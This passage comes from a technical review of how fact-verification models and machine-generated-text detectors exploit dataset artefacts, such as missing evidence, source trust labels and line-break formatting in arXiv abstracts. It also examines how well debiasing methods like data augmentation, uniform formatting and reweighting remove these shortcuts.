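All the claims were originally supported or refuted, so when a model correctly switches to NOT ENOUGH INFO, its accuracy falls and its sensitivity rises. Without special training, GPT-4o-mini had a sensitivity of 54.9% on FEVER and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 75.2%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the remaining sentences are sometimes still enough to support or refute the claim.

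The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER in two ways. One used only claims with their evidence. The other, called REAL, added a copy of each claim with the evidence removed and the label changed to NOT ENOUGH INFO. Each claim and its copy form a contrasting pair, similar to those researchers had used to debias smaller models.

| Llama-3.1-8B | FEVER accuracy | FEVER sensitivity | Climate-FEVER accuracy | Climate-FEVER sensitivity |
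|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 83.1% | 43.8% | 69.4% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 84.5% | 3.9% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% | 74.9% | 95.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate and much less sensitive to having its evidence removed. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memorised knowledge. A simpler explanation is that they excluded all of FEVER's NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, so ordinary fine-tuning taught the model that this answer was never correct. The model may also have learned cues in the wording of FEVER's claims.

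Deleting evidence did move the untuned model's internal state towards the state produced by a prompt with no evidence. But the no-evidence prompt still contains the claim, so the result is consistent with the model relying on either the claim's wording or its own memory. Evidence that supports the opposite verdict would make a better test, because the model could then respond correctly without the missing label.

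REAL nearly removed the problem on FEVER, and its effect carried over to climate claims the model had not trained on. But it scored almost ten points below ordinary fine-tuning on Climate-FEVER, where it may have learned to abstain too readily.

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, recorded models' verdicts without evidence, then supplied evidence against each verdict, which was false where the verdict had been right and true where it had been wrong. Qwen3-32B judged 87.7% of the claims correctly without evidence but only 44.7% after the false evidence. The researchers count this as a failure, because a fact-checker in use should resist false information. Under FEVER's standard, a verdict only has to match the evidence supplied, so the model was right to change its answer.

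The two standards agree when the evidence is true, and Qwen3-32B did badly in this case. When it had consistently given the same wrong verdict without evidence, true evidence corrected it only 30% of the time. False evidence overturned consistently correct verdicts 49% of the time. Llama3-8B was even less balanced, at 31% and 70%. A model that followed its evidence would be close to 100% on both measures, and one that relied on its memory would be close to zero. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this text may have a recognisable style, which could explain part of the difference.

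Pretraining can change how much a model relies on memory and how much on the evidence it is given. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model pretrained with access to search. It answered fewer questions correctly from memory, but it was more likely to adopt the answer in the evidence it was given, especially when that evidence was false.

### Swapping the labels on sources

Retrieval also introduces cues that FEVER's models were never given. Some systems attach a reliability label to each source. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how models use these labels. Their rule is that the content of the evidence should determine the verdict, while the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it requests more evidence.

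The TrustSwap test changes every HIGH label to LOW and every LOW label to HIGH, but keeps the evidence text and source names the same. Before and after the swap, the model gives a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes-or-no request for further search. The main measure is the flip rate, which directly measures reliance on the labels. It is how often the verdict changes among cases where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in one of the two versions.

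The researchers used 984 claims from AVeriTeC, 400 from CONFACT, whose sources often conflict, and 200 from SciFact. They used two prompts for each dataset, making six settings. The main setting paired AVeriTeC with a prompt that explained the labels but gave no advice about them.

Confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but verdicts also changed when they should have stayed the same. The table divides the verdict changes in the main setting into reversals (SUPPORTS to REFUTES or the opposite) and changes to or from NOT ENOUGH INFO. Veri-R1 is an existing fact-checker trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

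| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Changes involving NOT ENOUGH INFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

Across all six settings, the flip rate ranged from 4% to 23% for the Qwen3 models and from 16% to 50% for Veri-R1, which had to use an unfamiliar prompt format. In a typical flip, two passages from ice.gov gave figures for gang members the US immigration agency had removed. The trained 4B model answered SUPPORTS with 0.95 confidence when the labels were HIGH, but answered NOT ENOUGH INFO and asked for more search when they were LOW.

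Some flips may have little to do with trust, because language models also react to meaningless changes. Pavlíček and colleagues asked a model about each of 300 claims five times, with the passages in different orders, and it gave the same verdict every time for only 200 of them. TrustSwap has no comparable control, such as changing an irrelevant label. However, of the 943 sets of AVeriTeC evidence that its swap could alter, 700 (74%) had HIGH labels but no LOW ones, so the swap lowered trust. For the trained 4B model, 95% of switches to NOT ENOUGH INFO occurred in these sets, so the labels clearly caused many of them. These sets also accounted for 74% of reversals, which is the share one would expect if reversals had nothing to do with the direction of the change.

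Su and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models not to let the label change the verdict. It raised the flip rate in 14 of 15 comparisons, and from 8.9% to 20.0% for the trained 4B model on AVeriTeC. But the prompt also advised models to request more search "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" when only low-trust sources were available. Most of the extra flips were abstentions, so the models may have been following this second instruction. The result therefore doesn't show that instructions in general cannot work.

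Reinforcement learning raised the flip rate of the 8B model in all six settings, although the reward did not refer to the source labels. The training data contained an artefact, since every claim with a LOW source was labelled REFUTES and all other claims had only HIGH sources. A model that learned this pattern should switch to REFUTES when its sources lose their HIGH labels. In the main setting, though, reversals became rarer, while changes involving NOT ENOUGH INFO doubled. The model had also become more cautious in general, answering NOT ENOUGH INFO for 26% of claims, up from 16%, which could explain much of the increase.

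### Training on both versions

To reduce the verdict flips, Su and colleagues trained the model on every labelled claim twice, once with the original trust labels and once with them swapped, and rewarded the same verdict both times. They call this trust-swap augmentation. A single source's LOW or HIGH label then no longer reveals the verdict, but the model's confidence and search requests can still change with the labels.

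At 4B, the flip rate fell by between 7% and 35% of its previous value in four of the six settings and did not change significantly in the two SciFact settings. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In the main setting, the labels affected confidence and search requests about as much as before. The researchers also tested two changes that the model had not seen in training: removing all labels, and lowering each HIGH or MEDIUM label by one step. The last column shows results with an added consistency reward, which gives a point when both verdicts are correct and subtracts one when they differ.

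| Change to the labels | Reinforcement learning | With augmentation | With augmentation and consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, as in training | 8.9% | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| All labels removed | 7.9% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Labels lowered one step | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Augmentation helped when the labels were removed, so the model had learned more than to ignore one particular swap. The improvement when the labels were lowered by one step is too small to distinguish from chance. Su and colleagues say the consistency reward improves results on the trained swap but not on unseen changes, but their figures are more mixed. The combined method did as well as plain augmentation when the labels were removed and significantly worse only when they were lowered.

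This is partial removal at best, because most of the flips remained and the rate of reversals was almost unchanged at 1.9%. Before augmentation, 29 AVeriTeC claims had flipped in at least four of five training runs. All 29 still flipped in at least one of the three augmented runs, and 23 flipped in all three. Augmentation mainly stabilised verdicts that had flipped only occasionally. At 8B, it had no detectable effect in any of the six settings, perhaps because that training used a quarter of the learning rate for the same number of steps.

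TrustSwap also cannot show whether reliance shifted to other cues. The HIGH and LOW labels depend on the source's domain, so a model that learns to ignore "LOW" can get similar information from "facebook.com", which stays in the prompt. Augmentation leaves another cue in the training data, because a claim with both HIGH and LOW sources is always labelled REFUTES and still has both after a swap. Changing the source names, or giving all of a claim's sources the same label, would test for these shifts.

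### When a source's reliability should count

One objection is that source reliability is legitimate evidence. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which introduced CONFACT, treats source credibility as something a fact-checker should use. A cautious system might reasonably decline to answer when it has only unreliable sources, but TrustSwap counts that as an error if the model would have answered with more reliable ones.

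Su and colleagues reply that the labels are not part of the evidence and may be outdated, wrong or manipulated. The CONFACT paper acknowledges that its ratings may be biased and don't reflect how a source's reliability varies by topic and over time. Su and colleagues also argue that a model's confidence and search requests can reflect doubt, so a fixed verdict loses no information. They accept that other rules are defensible, so they report reversals separately. If every source supports a claim, learning that they are all unreliable is a reason to doubt the claim, but not to decide that it is false.

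The reply works well when sources agree, but less well when they conflict. If a reliable source supports a claim and an unreliable one refutes it, the reliability labels may be the only reason to prefer one verdict. Low confidence can express doubt, but not which source is more likely to be right. In 167 of the 400 CONFACT claims, the evidence includes both HIGH and LOW sources. Rewarding the same verdict after a swap teaches the model to ignore reliability in such cases, even though it may need that information to reach the correct answer, just as it may need the negation in a FEVER claim.

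## What detectors of machine-generated text have learned

A text detector is a classifier that predicts whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Like a fact-verification model, it can score well by using artefacts of its training data. The claim-only test, which hides the evidence from the model, has no equivalent for detectors because their only input is the text. Style can also be real evidence of who wrote a text, whereas a claim's wording is no ground for a verdict.

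Researchers therefore have to work out which surface features come from the writer and which come from how the benchmark was built. It helps to ask whether a feature would still separate human from machine texts if both had been collected and processed in the same way.

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), some of whom also worked on the Symmetric set, took the first 500 words of New York Times articles and had GPT-2 add one sentence to each. After training on such examples, a detector called Grover distinguished the extended articles from purely human ones with 95% accuracy. The human articles came from the same newspaper and had matching lengths, so Grover could exploit few differences in how the two sets were assembled.

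Grover did much worse when a model had written all the added text and Grover had to judge whether that text was true. It separated true from false answers to questions about news articles with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Part of this gain came from an artefact of the labelling. An answer counted as false if it contained any false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and length alone gave 56% accuracy. When the false articles differed from real ones by one added and one deleted negation, accuracy was 53%. Style is therefore legitimate evidence of whether a machine wrote a text but, as in FEVER, a poor basis for judging whether the text is true.

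### A classifier that sees no words

*Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reported that detectors overfit to punctuation and whitespace. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, traced the problem to its source in ten collections of English scientific writing from six benchmarks. Each collection pairs human abstracts, introductions or peer reviews with texts that a model wrote from a title or prompt.

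A surface probe, a simple linear classifier, received 27 features of each text, such as its length, average word length and rates of punctuation, digits and line breaks. These features don't identify the words in the text, but the probe's macro F1 still ranged from 0.833 to 0.997.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy made the formatting uniform and repeated the test to find out which features mattered. They also measured how well four formatting features alone (line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) separated the classes. The table shows six of the ten collections. The last column is for a classifier that uses words and two-word phrases.

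| Collection | Probe, macro F1 | Probe, uniform formatting | Four formatting features, AUROC | Words, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval24, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING25, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| IDMGSP, introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
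| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

The abstracts from arXiv, a server for research papers, have a simple formatting artefact. Human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files and have a median line length of 76 characters, while machine abstracts came from a model's programming interface as a single block and have a median line length of about 480. In M4 and SemEval24, every human abstract also contains a double space, but only about 2% of machine abstracts do. A program that checked only for a double space would classify the SemEval24 abstracts with 99% accuracy.

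These three collections are not independent, because SemEval24 built on M4 and COLING25 extended SemEval24. The double spaces were no longer informative in COLING25, but line breaks still appeared in 90.6% of its human abstracts and 26.3% of its machine-generated ones.

### Writer or assembly

GPABench2 and CHEAT look much better. Formatting barely separates their classes, and the probe relies instead on average word length. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat this as a real difference between human and machine scientific prose. Word length is at least a property of the writing, but all the machine abstracts in these two benchmarks come from ChatGPT, with only a few prompts, so the difference could be specific to that model and those prompts.

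Some cues are harder to classify. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, found leftover chatbot phrases or refusals in 98.5% of the Claude texts in the DetectRL benchmark. Nearly 95% opened with a phrase such as "Here is". They trained a RoBERTa detector on these texts, and it labelled 492 of 560 human texts as machine-generated when they put such a phrase in front. When they trained it on data without the leftover phrases, it mislabelled only 16.

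The opening phrase does come from the model, so a detector that uses it has learned something about machine authorship. But it detects only unedited chatbot replies. Anyone passing the text off as their own would delete the phrase, and the benchmark's creators could have deleted it too.

In some corpora, researchers cannot separate the writer's style from traces of how the corpus was assembled. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines a Russian corpus in which no source supplied both human and machine texts. The name of the source alone separated the classes with a median AUROC of 1.0000, slightly better than 22 style features, at 0.9973. The style features may reflect the writers, the sources or both. This matters because people mostly use detectors on platforms that mix human and machine texts, where knowing the source does not help.

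### Rewrapping a text

The surface probe shows that a benchmark contains an artefact, but not that any detector relies on it. To measure reliance, Voznyuk and Grabovoy used format counterfactuals, which are copies of a text with the same words but different formatting. Their program first removes the original line breaks, extra spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. It then adds formatting typical of the human texts in the same collection. A check confirms that every letter and digit is unchanged.

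A detector might change its answer simply because any reformatting disturbs it. As a placebo, the program therefore also makes a version with the typical formatting of the machine texts. Let $h(x)$ be the machine-written text $x$ with human formatting and $m(x)$ the same text with machine formatting. Let $T$ be the set of machine texts that the detector $D$ originally classified correctly. The net flip rate, which the researchers call the Artifact Reliance Score, is

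$$\mathrm{ARS}_{\mathrm{net}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[D(h(x))=\text{human}]-\mathbf{1}[D(m(x))=\text{human}]\Bigr)$$

Each bracket counts 1 if the detector now calls the text human and 0 if it doesn't. The weakness of this measure is that it includes only texts the detector got right. A weak detector may have caught just those with unusually machine-like formatting, which human formatting changes most. The researchers' main measure therefore covers the whole set $M$ of machine texts and compares the detector's scores $s$, which run from 0 for human to 1 for machine:

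$$\Delta_{\mathrm{net}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}\bigl(s(m(x))-s(h(x))\bigr)$$

If a text scores 0.80 with machine formatting and 0.55 with human formatting, it contributes a difference of 0.25 to this average, even though the detector classifies both versions as machine-generated.

They tested three public detectors, none of them trained on these benchmarks. The first was released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The second is OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, and the third is RADAR, which was trained against a paraphrasing model that was itself trained to evade it. The first three columns of results are averages over the three sets of arXiv abstracts.

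| Detector | Machine abstracts caught | Net flip rate | Net score drop | Net score drop, IDMGSP | Net score drop, CHEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 37.6% | 48.5% | 0.225 | −0.171 | −0.010 |
| GPT-2 | 43.7% | 30.7% | 0.132 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| RADAR | 27.4% | 11.5% | −0.004 | 0.046 | 0.001 |

The HC3 detector relies heavily on line breaks. Its net flip rate ranged from 42% to 58% across the three sets of abstracts. The 58% is for M4, where the detector had caught only 183 of 500 machine-generated abstracts, so it amounts to about 106 texts. (The paper's own abstract gives 20–27% as the share of correct decisions reversed, but in the results that range is the average drop in score.)

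RADAR's average score hardly changed, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy take to mean that it doesn't rely on formatting. They are probably right, but RADAR missed nearly three-quarters of these abstracts to begin with, so its scores had little room to fall.

IDMGSP provides the best check on the method because its formatting pattern is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of its machine-written introductions and none of the human ones. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of human authorship, machine formatting should cause more errors here than human formatting. Machine formatting reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, compared with 7.9% for human formatting. If the effect came from choosing easily disturbed texts, it would not have changed direction. On CHEAT, where human and machine formatting hardly differ, there was no clear effect.

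The cue also works in only one direction. Giving human texts machine formatting reversed at most 2% of correct decisions for any of the three detectors. Someone could therefore hide a machine-written abstract from the HC3 detector by rewrapping its lines, but a person who writes without line breaks is little more likely to be falsely accused. The detector may have learned the cue from formatting differences in its training data, though this experiment did not examine that data.

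The surface probe predicted well where the HC3 detector would rely on formatting. Across the ten collections, the rank correlation between the probe's macro F1 and the net flip rate was 0.94, counting the reversed result on IDMGSP as the lowest reliance. Ranking the flip rates by size, regardless of direction, gives a correlation of 0.84, which is still high for a test that takes so little effort. But ten collections, several of them related, are too few for a precise estimate.

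### A cue that some models cannot see

Tokenisers, the programs that split a text into tokens for a language model, differ in what they keep. RoBERTa's preserves line breaks and repeated spaces. The one in DeBERTa-v3 collapses repeated spaces and discards line breaks, so an abstract produces exactly the same tokens before and after rewrapping. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on the arXiv abstracts and compared their macro F1 with the surface probe's:

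| Collection | Surface probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval24 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING25 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

In FEVER models, debiasing left negation easy to extract from the representation. DeBERTa, by contrast, cannot rely on line breaks, because a design choice made for other reasons keeps them from reaching the model. A leaderboard based on these abstracts would rank RoBERTa far above DeBERTa for a reason unrelated to recognising machine prose.

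However, whitespace probably does not explain the whole gap of about 0.3. A simple classifier based on words reached 0.880 on SemEval24, well above DeBERTa's 0.711, so DeBERTa also failed to use evidence in the wording. Voznyuk and Grabovoy accept that a larger or better-tuned model might do better. The comparison also explains why their surface probe could beat all the detectors in their first set of results. DeBERTa was the only detector they had trained on the abstracts, and it could not detect the main cue.

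### Why detectors fail on other texts

Detectors have long done best on text that resembles their training data. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, tested 12 detectors on text from 11 models, with thresholds set so that 5% of human texts were wrongly flagged. A RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output caught 99.6% of GPT-2's news articles but only 41.5% of GPT-4's. Another detector, RADAR, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews. The RAID dataset has formatting artefacts, including numbered lists in the machine-written recipes, but according to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, *RAID* estimated that these had little effect on detection.

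The evidence that artefacts of dataset assembly cause such failures is mixed. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained detectors on each of their ten collections and tested them on the other nine. The surface probe's score did not correlate significantly with how much accuracy the detectors lost (correlation −0.16, p = 0.65). Dingfelder and Riess found that a detector trained on contaminated Claude abstracts transferred to other kinds of text slightly better than one trained on cleaned abstracts (AUROC 0.878 versus 0.854, both tested on cleaned data).

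The first result may have arisen because the nine test collections include some that are very similar to the training data. A RoBERTa detector that has learned to rely on line breaks in M4's abstracts can use the same cue on the other two sets of arXiv abstracts, which hides its weakness. On four benchmarks without this cue, RoBERTa detectors trained on arXiv abstracts scored 0.333, the score a model gets by giving every text the same label. An artefact can therefore make a detector fail completely, even though the probe did not predict average losses.

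In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) examined what classifiers had learned from two other corpora. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, while COLING covers a wider range, including scientific papers and peer reviews. They trained four standard classifiers on 30 linguistic and structural features of each text. Classifiers trained on PAN CLEF had F1 scores of 95 to 97 (out of 100) on that corpus but only 67 to 77 on COLING. Those trained on COLING scored 76 to 80 on COLING and 78 to 83 on PAN CLEF.

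To explain the drop, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. On PAN CLEF, the most important feature was the diversity of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how much a standard program could compress the text. The researchers conclude that the classifiers had learned patterns specific to each corpus instead of signs of machine authorship.

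The paragraph count supports this conclusion well. Machine texts that the COLING classifier caught had a median of one paragraph, as did human texts that it wrongly flagged, while human texts that it recognised had a median of 17. But Pudasaini and colleagues counted every non-empty line as a paragraph, and COLING is the shared-task dataset whose human arXiv abstracts kept their line breaks. A 200-word abstract wrapped at 76 characters takes about 17 lines. Some of these "paragraphs" are therefore probably the artefact that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found, though nobody has checked how many.

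Other parts of the study are weaker. Different features could matter in fiction and in scientific prose even if both classifiers had learned real signs of machine authorship. The parts-of-speech feature also seems flawed. Pudasaini and colleagues define it as an entropy, but its average for human texts is about 2.3 in PAN CLEF and 12.0 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would need at least 4,096 parts of speech, but taggers for English use a few dozen. If the calculation differed between the corpora, the classifiers trained on PAN CLEF would have failed on COLING whatever they had learned.

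The apparent success of classifiers trained on COLING and tested on PAN CLEF is also doubtful. Most of them barely beat the F1 of about 78 that a program would get by calling every PAN CLEF text machine-generated. In a sample of 10,000 COLING texts, the best of them wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts, a 74% error rate that is hard to see in an F1 score of about 80.

Detectors also seem to learn the writing habits of particular models. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) reports that using the same text-generating models in training and testing mattered more than using similar prompts. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) links detectors' poorer performance on new data to changes in features such as pronouns, verb tense and passive voice. The features that mattered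 varied with the detector and the training data, so the detectors had not all learned a single style of machine writing.

### When a real signal reverses

Even a stylistic feature that separates human from machine writing across many models can indicate the wrong class in other settings. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, studied models that imitate individual authors. They trained three language models further on the books of each of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. The models then continued passages by these authors from the first 30 tokens.

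Gao and colleagues tested seven detectors that need no training on labelled texts. Most of these use another language model to measure how predictable a text is, on the assumption that machine writing is more predictable than human writing. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary text from ChatGPT but 0.087 on the literary imitations by Qwen3-4B. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector still separated the two kinds of text well, but it rated the human texts as more machine-like. Reversing its scores would have given 0.913. The AUROC of a detector based on entropy rose from between 0.26 and 0.41 on ordinary text to 0.76 on the same imitations.

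To find the feature responsible, the researchers recorded how GPT-2 represented human and machine texts internally. Let $v_G$ be the difference between a machine text and a human text in ordinary writing, and $v_S$ the same difference in personalised writing. They searched for the direction $w$, of length 1, that minimises

$$\sum (w\cdot v_G)(w\cdot v_S)$$

The product is negative when machine texts lie above human ones along $w$ in one kind of writing and below them in the other. The direction with the lowest total is therefore the feature that reverses most strongly between the two kinds. Across 45 datasets, the machine–human difference along this direction had rank correlations with detector performance stronger than −0.77 for six of the seven detectors.

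That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most detectors did well on ordinary text and badly on literary imitations, so almost any feature that reversed between the two would correlate with their performance. In a more convincing test, Gao and colleagues shuffled the tokens of texts to destroy their meaning and built sets that differed along the reversing direction, along an unrelated one, or at random. The detectors separated the sets well only when the sets differed along the reversing direction, so the detectors do respond to this feature.

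Gao and colleagues relate the feature to the diversity of a text. Human writing is usually more varied than machine writing, but their personalised imitations could be more varied and less coherent than the originals. If this is right, the detectors were using real evidence about the writer, and removing every artefact of how the dataset was assembled would not have prevented their errors.

Another explanation is that the benchmark may be partly to blame. The detectors' language models were probably pretrained on Austen and Twain, which would make the human passages unusually predictable and therefore machine-like. Results on blog posts, which the models are less likely to have memorised, are consistent with this. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on the blog posts ranged from 0.58 to 0.99, so it did worse on some imitations but never fell below chance. However, the blog imitations also came from larger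 models that were prompted with a few examples instead of fine-tuned, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Repeating the literary test with books published after the detectors' language models were trained would help separate them.

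## What happened when detectors were debiased

The line breaks in the arXiv abstracts should be easier to remove than "did not" in FEVER, because they have no bearing on who wrote an abstract and a program can delete them without changing a word. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tried two debiasing methods on their ten collections of scientific writing. One made the formatting uniform before training, and the other reweighted the training examples, as researchers had done on FEVER.

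They trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on each collection and tested them on the other nine, leaving out test texts that nearly duplicated a training text. The table gives the average macro F1 over three runs. Small discrepancies in the last column are due to rounding.

| Model | Training | Same collection | Other collections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Original text | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
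| RoBERTa | Uniform formatting | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |
| RoBERTa | Reweighting | 0.836 | 0.657 | 0.179 |
| DeBERTa | Original text | 0.878 | 0.649 | 0.229 |
| DeBERTa | Uniform formatting | 0.878 | 0.651 | 0.227 |
| DeBERTa | Reweighting | 0.773 | 0.597 | 0.175 |

### Making the formatting uniform

Uniform formatting lowered RoBERTa's score by 7.4 points on the collection it had trained on. About nine-tenths of that loss came from the three sets of arXiv abstracts, where the score fell by 22.5 points on average. Scores on collections without the line-break cue hardly changed. DeBERTa, which serves as a control because its tokeniser discards line breaks, also barely changed. Nearly all of RoBERTa's loss therefore came from the cue, whereas in the FEVER experiments researchers could not tell how much of the lost accuracy came from the cue and how much from wasted training examples.

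The average gain of three points on other collections understates the benefit. Debiasing raised RoBERTa's score from 0.333 to 0.652 when the model was trained on arXiv abstracts and tested on the four collections unrelated to M4. These cases are 12 of the 90 pairs of training and test collections. If all pairs count equally, they alone would have raised the average by 4.3 points, so scores on the other pairs must have fallen slightly overall. This is probably because detectors trained on one set of arXiv abstracts could no longer use the cue that set shared with the other two.

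The improvement also depended heavily on the training set. The score on the unrelated collections reached 0.744 after training on COLING25 and 0.680 after SemEval24, but only 0.530 after M4. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The M4 detector no longer relied on the number of line breaks, but it had learned little that helped it classify texts from other collections.

If the same program also processes the texts that a detector later judges, two copies of an abstract that differ only in their line breaks become identical. The line-break cue is then absent from the data, so the model cannot encode it or rely on it. None of the FEVER methods achieved this for "did not". These scores cannot show whether the detector came to rely more on another artefact.

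### Reweighting with a bias model that is almost always right

For the second remedy, Voznyuk and Grabovoy used their surface probe as the bias model. They applied the reweighting that Lyu and colleagues tested on FEVER, which gives each training example $i$ the weight $w_i=1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the bias model assigns to the correct label. They then divided the weights by their average and capped them at ten times the average.

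A claim-only BERT gets 38% of FEVER's development claims wrong, so a bias model of that kind leaves many examples with substantial weight. On the arXiv abstracts, the surface probe assigns about 99% probability to the right answer, which gives a typical example a weight of 0.01. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute the worst result, on SemEval24, to these tiny weights. Both models there gave every text the same label.

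This explanation seems incomplete. If every weight were 0.01, dividing by the average would turn each one into 1, which is the same as ordinary training. The training set also contained equal numbers of human and machine texts, so the model had no majority label to default to until the weighting gave one label a larger total weight.

The cap may have done so. Suppose that the bias model looks only for double spaces, which occur in every human abstract in SemEval24 and 2% of the machine ones, and that its probabilities match these frequencies exactly. For 10,000 abstracts of each kind, the weights are as follows:

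| Abstracts | Number | Weight | Divided by the average | After the cap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, double space | 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Machine, double space | 200 | 0.98 | 50 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Machine, no double space | 9,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the cap, human and machine texts have the same total weight. After it, human texts count five times as much, so a detector that labels every text human is right on 83% of the weighted data. Nobody has tested this account, and the real probe used 27 features, but it would explain why DeBERTa also collapsed even though that model cannot detect the cue. Removing the cap would not help much, because 200 machine abstracts would then carry half the total training weight.

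Reweighting needs examples that contradict the cue, and here there were hardly any. Sanh and colleagues encountered the same limit when the digit they planted nearly always matched the label. Product of experts should have the same problem, because its gradient also shrinks towards zero on examples that the bias model gets right with near certainty.

Reweighting helped slightly on collections where the probe was less certain, though I would not rely on gains this small. With reweighting, RoBERTa's score on other collections rose from 0.733 to 0.748 when it was trained on GPABench2's computer science abstracts, from 0.748 to 0.751 when trained on its physics abstracts, and from 0.669 to 0.684 when trained on IDMGSP.

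Even the average over all ten collections had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8 points between runs, so the improvement could be due to chance. The gap was smaller after reweighting (0.179) only because the score on the training collection fell, so it does not show that the method worked.

### A cue with no exceptions

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of this problem in misinformation detectors, which judge whether a text is true from the text alone. They used Llama 3 to rewrite the texts in 16 datasets so that each carried one version of a chosen feature, such as positive or negative sentiment. In the training data, true texts had one version and false texts had the other. They reversed this pairing in the test data, so a detector that relies on the feature scores close to zero.

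The next table gives average accuracy. The second column of results shows the best of three detectors that Wan and colleagues class as debiasing methods. The last three columns show BERT's accuracy when a language model rewrote every text again before both training and prediction. The language model paraphrased each text, summarised it without irrelevant details, or made the chosen feature neutral.

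| Cue | BERT | Best debiasing detector | BERT, paraphrase | BERT, summary | BERT, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.1% | 78.4% | – | – | – |
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 17.0% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 14.9% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 16.1% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 73.7% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |

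The detectors clearly learned the cues. Training on the sentiment version made DeBERTa better at classifying sentiment on two unrelated datasets. Imitating young and old authors did little harm, but human judges could not recognise the intended age or gender in the rewritten texts, so the detectors had hardly any cue to learn.

Wan and colleagues conclude that changing the model is not enough and that the data has to change. Their experiment made this conclusion almost inevitable, because the cue matched the label throughout training and the data therefore contained no evidence that the cue was the wrong thing to learn. The accuracy of prompted versions of Mistral and Llama 3 held up well, but these models had not trained on the altered texts, and their ordinary accuracies of 53.9% and 58.8% had little room to fall.

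Rewriting the texts again restored much of the accuracy when the cue was tone or word choice. The paper's largest relative improvement, 838%, is a rise from 6.8% to 63.9%, which is still well below normal. When the cue was sentiment or general rewriting, BERT stayed below 50% with every method, so it still gave the answer the cue pointed to more often than the correct one. Paraphrasing did little to remove the sentiment cue, presumably because a good paraphrase preserves sentiment. Where there was no effective cue, rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy by about two points.

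This remedy cannot work for text detectors. Once a language model has paraphrased a human text, the text is no longer human-written, so the paraphrasing would destroy the evidence used for detection.

### The cues that remain

After the formatting was made uniform, RoBERTa still scored 0.216 lower on other collections than on the one it was trained on, a gap about two-thirds the size of the original. DeBERTa's gap was nearly the same size, although its input had never included line breaks. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause. One possible cause is average word length, which separates human from machine abstracts in GPABench2 and CHEAT and which reformatting cannot remove.

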